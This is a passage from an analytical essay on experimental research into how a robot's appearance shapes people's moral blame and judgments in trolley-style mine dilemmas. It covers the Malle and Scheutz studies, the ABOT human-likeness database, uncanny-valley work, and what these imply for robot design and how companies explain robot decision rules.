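People who refuse to blame machines could account for much of this change. Their blame ratings of zero lower the robot's average for both decisions but don't affect the human's. As a result, the robot seems to get less blame for acting than it otherwise would, and some of its extra blame for not acting disappears.

In Experiment 1, 35.5 percent of people refused to blame an artificial agent, and the published figures allow a rough correction for this. If all of them gave the mechanical robot a zero, its average blame rating among the remaining readers would be 24.0 / 0.645, or about 37, for action and 31.4 / 0.645, or about 49, for inaction. That would be 11 points less blame than the human received for action and 21 points more for inaction. The same calculation for Experiment 3, where 26 percent refused, gives about 5 points less for action and 20 more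 for inaction.

These are upper limits, because not every refuser chose zero, but they show that the 2016 results could be much closer to the later ones than the averages suggest. Among people willing to blame a robot, the main difference may always have been that they blamed it more for doing nothing. A zero is still a meaningful answer, because someone who thinks a machine deserves no blame has judged it differently from a human, and the idea of excusing humans does not explain that judgment.

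People refused to blame the two robots at similar rates in Experiments 1 and 2, so refusals are less of a problem for comparing them. If a humanoid drawing helps people imagine the robot facing a hard choice, it should lower blame for inaction. If a mechanical drawing makes people more willing to accept a sacrifice, it should lower blame for action. Malle and Scheutz tested only the difference between the two kinds of blame, so it is unclear from their analysis which of these happened, if either did.

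## What the finding means for how robots should look

Malle and Scheutz end their 2016 paper by asking whether anyone wants robots that look human, and that people treat as human, when their capacities are nowhere near human. Designers control how a robot looks, and people judge what it can do by its looks. A human-like look encourages them to apply human standards, apparently even moral ones. If the robot lacks the matching capacities, people will eventually predict its behaviour wrongly, feel let down and find it harder to work with. Malle and Scheutz worry most about designs that deceive people about a robot's moral faculties, because a wrong prediction can do serious harm when lives are at stake.

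A miner deciding whether it is safe to work on the side rail might see that the robot at the switch has a human face and assume that it would hesitate to kill him, as a repairman might. But if the robot only counts lives, it would send a runaway train towards him without delay. He might be more careful if the robot were a steel box with an arm.

Malle and Scheutz want a robot's looks to match its capacities, which does not always mean giving it a mechanical body. They think engineers should equip robots with moral competence, and if someone built a robot that could weigh a moral decision well, a crude mechanical body would lead people to underestimate it.

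The 2016 experiments are relevant only to the claim that a human-like look encourages people to apply human standards, and they support it weakly. No participant worked with a robot, predicted what it would do or had a chance to be disappointed by it. People can also blame a robot in the same pattern as they blame humans without believing that it has a conscience.

### One rule in two bodies

Suppose a mining company programs its robots to divert a runaway train whenever this saves more people than it kills, and must choose a body for them. In Experiment 1, people blamed the mechanical robot less for diverting the train (24.0) than for leaving it alone (31.4), but blamed the humanoid robot 10.3 points more for diverting it than for leaving it alone. If the company relied on these averages to minimize blame, it would choose the mechanical body or, if it insisted on a humanoid one, program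 the robots never to divert the train.

The evidence is much too weak for a company to match a robot's decision rule to its body. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between the two robots runs from about −4 to +40 points, so the body might matter a great deal or not at all. A company going by Experiment 2 would have had no reason to match them.

Since the company has already settled on a rule, it also needs to know which body gets less blame for diverting the train, which Malle and Scheutz did not test separately. If people gave both robots 24.0 points of blame for diverting the train but gave the humanoid robot only 13.7 for leaving it alone, the humanoid robot's blame difference would be the 10.3 points observed, but the choice of body would not affect how much blame a robot that always diverts receives.

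Reducing blame would be an odd reason to choose a robot's appearance, even if the evidence were strong. Appearance doesn't change who dies, and if it makes people more forgiving of a bad rule, the company has less reason to correct that rule. Some of the blame may also shift to the company, since many participants who refused to blame a machine held its programmers responsible.

### Which features carry the signal?

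A designer who accepts the argument still needs to know what makes a robot look human. While developing the 2016 drawings, the researchers and their illustrator tried different heights, widths, eyes, limbs, hats and clothes, taking ideas from films, science fiction and the popular press. They designed each robot as a whole, so their experiments cannot show which details mattered.

In *What is Human-like* (2018), Phillips, Zhao and colleagues, including Malle, broke human-likeness down into its parts using a database of real robots, which they called the Anthropomorphic Robot Database, or ABOT. The journalist Paul Marks described an early version in Communications of the ACM; it had photographs of 200 robots and questions about 18 physical features. By 2019, Malle was reporting on 251 robots and 16 features, which his group had narrowed down from 29 in earlier research. For this version, 1,216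 people each looked for a single feature, such as arms or eyelashes, in more than 50 robots.

The group then used principal components analysis, a method that finds features which tend to occur together and combines them into a few dimensions. There were three:

- **Body-manipulators:** torso, arms, hands, fingers and legs
- **Facial features:** head, face, eyes and mouth
- **Surface look:** skin, hair, eyelashes, eyebrows, nose, clothing and signs of gender

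Together these dimensions account for 73.5 percent of the variation in the 16 features. They also predict about 80 percent of the variation in how human-like the robots looked to another 144 people. In *ABOT 2.0*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the database to 300 robots. They list a fourth dimension for the original database, mechanical locomotion (wheels and treads).

Each robot has an overall score from 0 to 100. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) gives 9.85 for Toyota's Human Support Robot and 96.95 for Nadine, a lifelike android. Small details can shift the score. According to Marks, adding eyebrows to a robot with a head, face, nose and eyes raises its score from 23.7 to 30.1.

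Robots with nearly the same score can look different. Nao, a doll-sized walking robot with a clear face, scores 45.9, and Metal Rebel, which has a human-like body but not much of a face, scores 45.1. "Mechanical" and "humanoid" are therefore rather coarse labels, and a designer could give a robot human hands for its work without giving it a human face.

Malle's study of perceived mind used 24 robots from the high and low ends of each dimension of appearance, and 510 people each rated the mental capacities of one robot. A human-like look correlated with perceived social and moral understanding (.52), feeling (.60) and dealing with the physical world (.49). In an earlier talk, summarised in Robohub's *What People See in a Robot* (2018), Malle said that the dimensions of appearance predicted these inferences separately.

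This study supports the design argument better than the blame ratings do, because it measured what people believe a robot is capable of. But it included only 24 robots, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of .52 is wide, from about .15 to .76. Malle's group also found no real robot that had human-like skin and hair but lacked a face, so they could not fully separate the effect of skin and hair from that of a face. *Robots with Display Screens*, which offers narrower evidence about faces, found that people ascribed more mind to a robot when the face on its screen was more human-like.

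People may overestimate a robot's physical skills as well as its moral ones. In October 2026, Robohub reported that humanoid robots could sprint and box, but that no robot system could yet reliably do the laundry from start to finish.

Some roboticists doubt that photographs can show what makes a robot seem human. Tony Belpaeme, of the University of Plymouth, told Marks that photographs leave out movement and hide a robot's size, and that meeting a robot leaves a different impression. Rodolphe Gelin, whose company made Nao, thought that gestures, speech and behaviour mattered more than hair or eyebrows. *Beyond human-likeness* partly supports them. In that study, 42 people played games against a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot and a computer. The players attributed more mind to the more human-like opponents, but how social an opponent seemed influenced their judgments more.

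### Do human looks bring human judgments?

If a human-like look leads people to apply human standards, they should judge a robot more like a human the more human it looks. Laakasuo, Palomäki and Köbis (2021), in *Moral Uncanny Valley*, found that this pattern does not always hold for robots that look almost human. Many people feel uneasy about such robots, though not about plainly mechanical ones, an effect known as the "uncanny valley".

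They showed each participant one of four agents: a man, Honda's robot Asimo, the android Sonny from the film *I, Robot*, or Sonny blended with a human face. In three or four dilemmas, the agent either sacrificed someone to save others or refused to, and participants rated from 1 to 7 how moral each decision was. The first study had 150 participants, recruited at a Finnish library, and the second had 398 online.

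In both studies, people rated the decisions of Sonny and the blended face as less moral than those of the man and Asimo. In the larger study, the gap averaged about 0.4 points and did not depend noticeably on what the agent had decided. People rated all three robots about equally capable of agency (4.3 to 4.6 out of 7), so differences in perceived agency probably don't explain the gap.

This does not necessarily contradict the 2016 result. A drawing of a humanoid robot may have seemed closer to Asimo, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine, and people judged Asimo much as they judged the man. All the robots in the 2021 study had a human shape, so it provides little evidence about mechanical ones.

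In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, Laakasuo (2023) tested 624 participants using full-body photographs of a man and four real robots. This time, the effect of appearance depended on the agent's decision. When the agent sacrificed someone, people rated the two creepiest robots as less moral than the man and a pleasant-looking robot (p = .04). When it refused, they rated the two creepiest robots as more moral (p = .02), which Laakasuo had not predicted.

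One of the two creepy robots was a lifelike android, and the other looked very mechanical. Most of the effect came from the mechanical one, so human-likeness seems unlikely to explain it. When Laakasuo adjusted for how creepy each agent seemed, the lower ratings for sacrificing someone were no longer significant, but the higher ratings for refusing remained. Adjusting for perceived mind made little difference.

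The result for the mechanical robot is nearly the opposite of the 2016 result, in which people blamed a mechanical robot less than a human for the sacrifice. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

| Study | Images | Dilemma | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malle and Scheutz | Drawings | Mine accident, with a switch or a chute | How much blame the agent deserves | In two of three experiments, a different pattern for the mechanical robot than for the human |
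| Laakasuo and colleagues | Realistic faces | Several high-conflict dilemmas | How moral the decision was | Uncanny robots rated lower for either decision |
| Laakasuo, Study 1 | Full-body photographs | Several high-conflict dilemmas | How moral the decision was | Creepy robots rated lower for sacrificing, higher for refusing |
| Laakasuo, Study 2 | Computer-generated faces | Several high-conflict dilemmas | How moral the decision was | No significant difference |

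Laakasuo thinks the difference in dilemmas is the most likely reason. In a high-conflict dilemma the agent is personally involved in the killing, for example by pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, whereas the robot in the mine only operates a switch. He considers the difference in questions less important, because ratings of blame and morality often produce similar results.

The 2016 data give some reason to doubt this. Malle and Scheutz found their effect in blame, but not reliably in the yes-or-no question about wrongness, which is closer to what Laakasuo asked. In Experiment 3, 32 percent of people called the humanoid robot's action wrong, compared with 18 percent for the mechanical robot. With about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The order of the questions may also matter, because Laakasuo's participants rated how creepy, moral and trustworthy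 the agent looked before they read any dilemma, which probably drew their attention to its appearance.

In Study 2, Laakasuo showed 221 library visitors computer-generated faces of a human, a robot or one of two blends, and found no effect on their judgments. He concludes that symbolic images are not enough to produce an effect, although simple drawings had one in 2016. But his estimate is imprecise. On the scale of the statistical contrast that both papers use, the confidence interval runs from −0.53 to 0.82, so the result is compatible with an effect as large as the 0.81 found in the larger 2021 study.

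Study 1 also comes close to testing whether mismatched expectations lead to disappointment. Laakasuo compared how moral each agent looked beforehand with how moral people found its decisions. The man looked the most moral, and people were most disappointed when he sacrificed someone. The android looked the least moral, and its decision to sacrifice someone was the only one in the study whose rating did not differ significantly from expectations. This fits the design argument, though a rating that starts low also has less room to drop.

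A robot's looks can also affect how people feel when it is the victim. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues showed 201 people a video of someone abusing a robot. Viewers reported more anger when the robot was humanoid (4.12) or two-legged (4.19) than when it was a six-legged "spider" (3.04). The videos showed different kinds of abuse, so the robot's shape may not be the only cause. If shape is a cause, workers at a mining company might be less willing to send humanoid robots into danger.

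### What designers signal besides looks

The 2016 story did not mention who had programmed the robot. In the experiment by Chen and Xie, people were as willing to let a robot make the sacrifice as they were to let a repairman make it, but mentioning the company's engineers made them less willing to let the robot do it. It also reduced the share who said the robot should divert the train, from 78.7 to 68.3 percent (p = .008), although the lower figure did not differ significantly from the repairman's. When asked whether the engineers should program the robot to divert the train, 65.3 percent said yes.

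Chen and Xie suggest two reasons for the drop. People may accept a terrible choice in an emergency but object when engineers turn it into a standing policy. They may also object to leaving such a choice to a machine at all. In participants' written explanations, the complaint that robots lack moral agency rose from 7.6 to 12.4 percent when the story mentioned the engineers. A language model sorted these explanations, and Chen and Xie treat the results as tentative.

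Because they did not ask about blame, it is unclear whether mentioning the engineers would lower blame for the robot by shifting it to them, or raise it because people object to the policy. It is also unclear whether the mention would matter more for a humanoid robot, whose looks may lead people to think it makes its own decisions.

What the mine company tells its workers may matter at least as much as the body it chooses for the robot. The company can explain in a sentence that its engineers wrote the rule and that the robot will divert a train to save the greater number. Fewer people may approve of the robot as a result, but the miner on the side rail will no longer have to guess from the robot's face what it would do.
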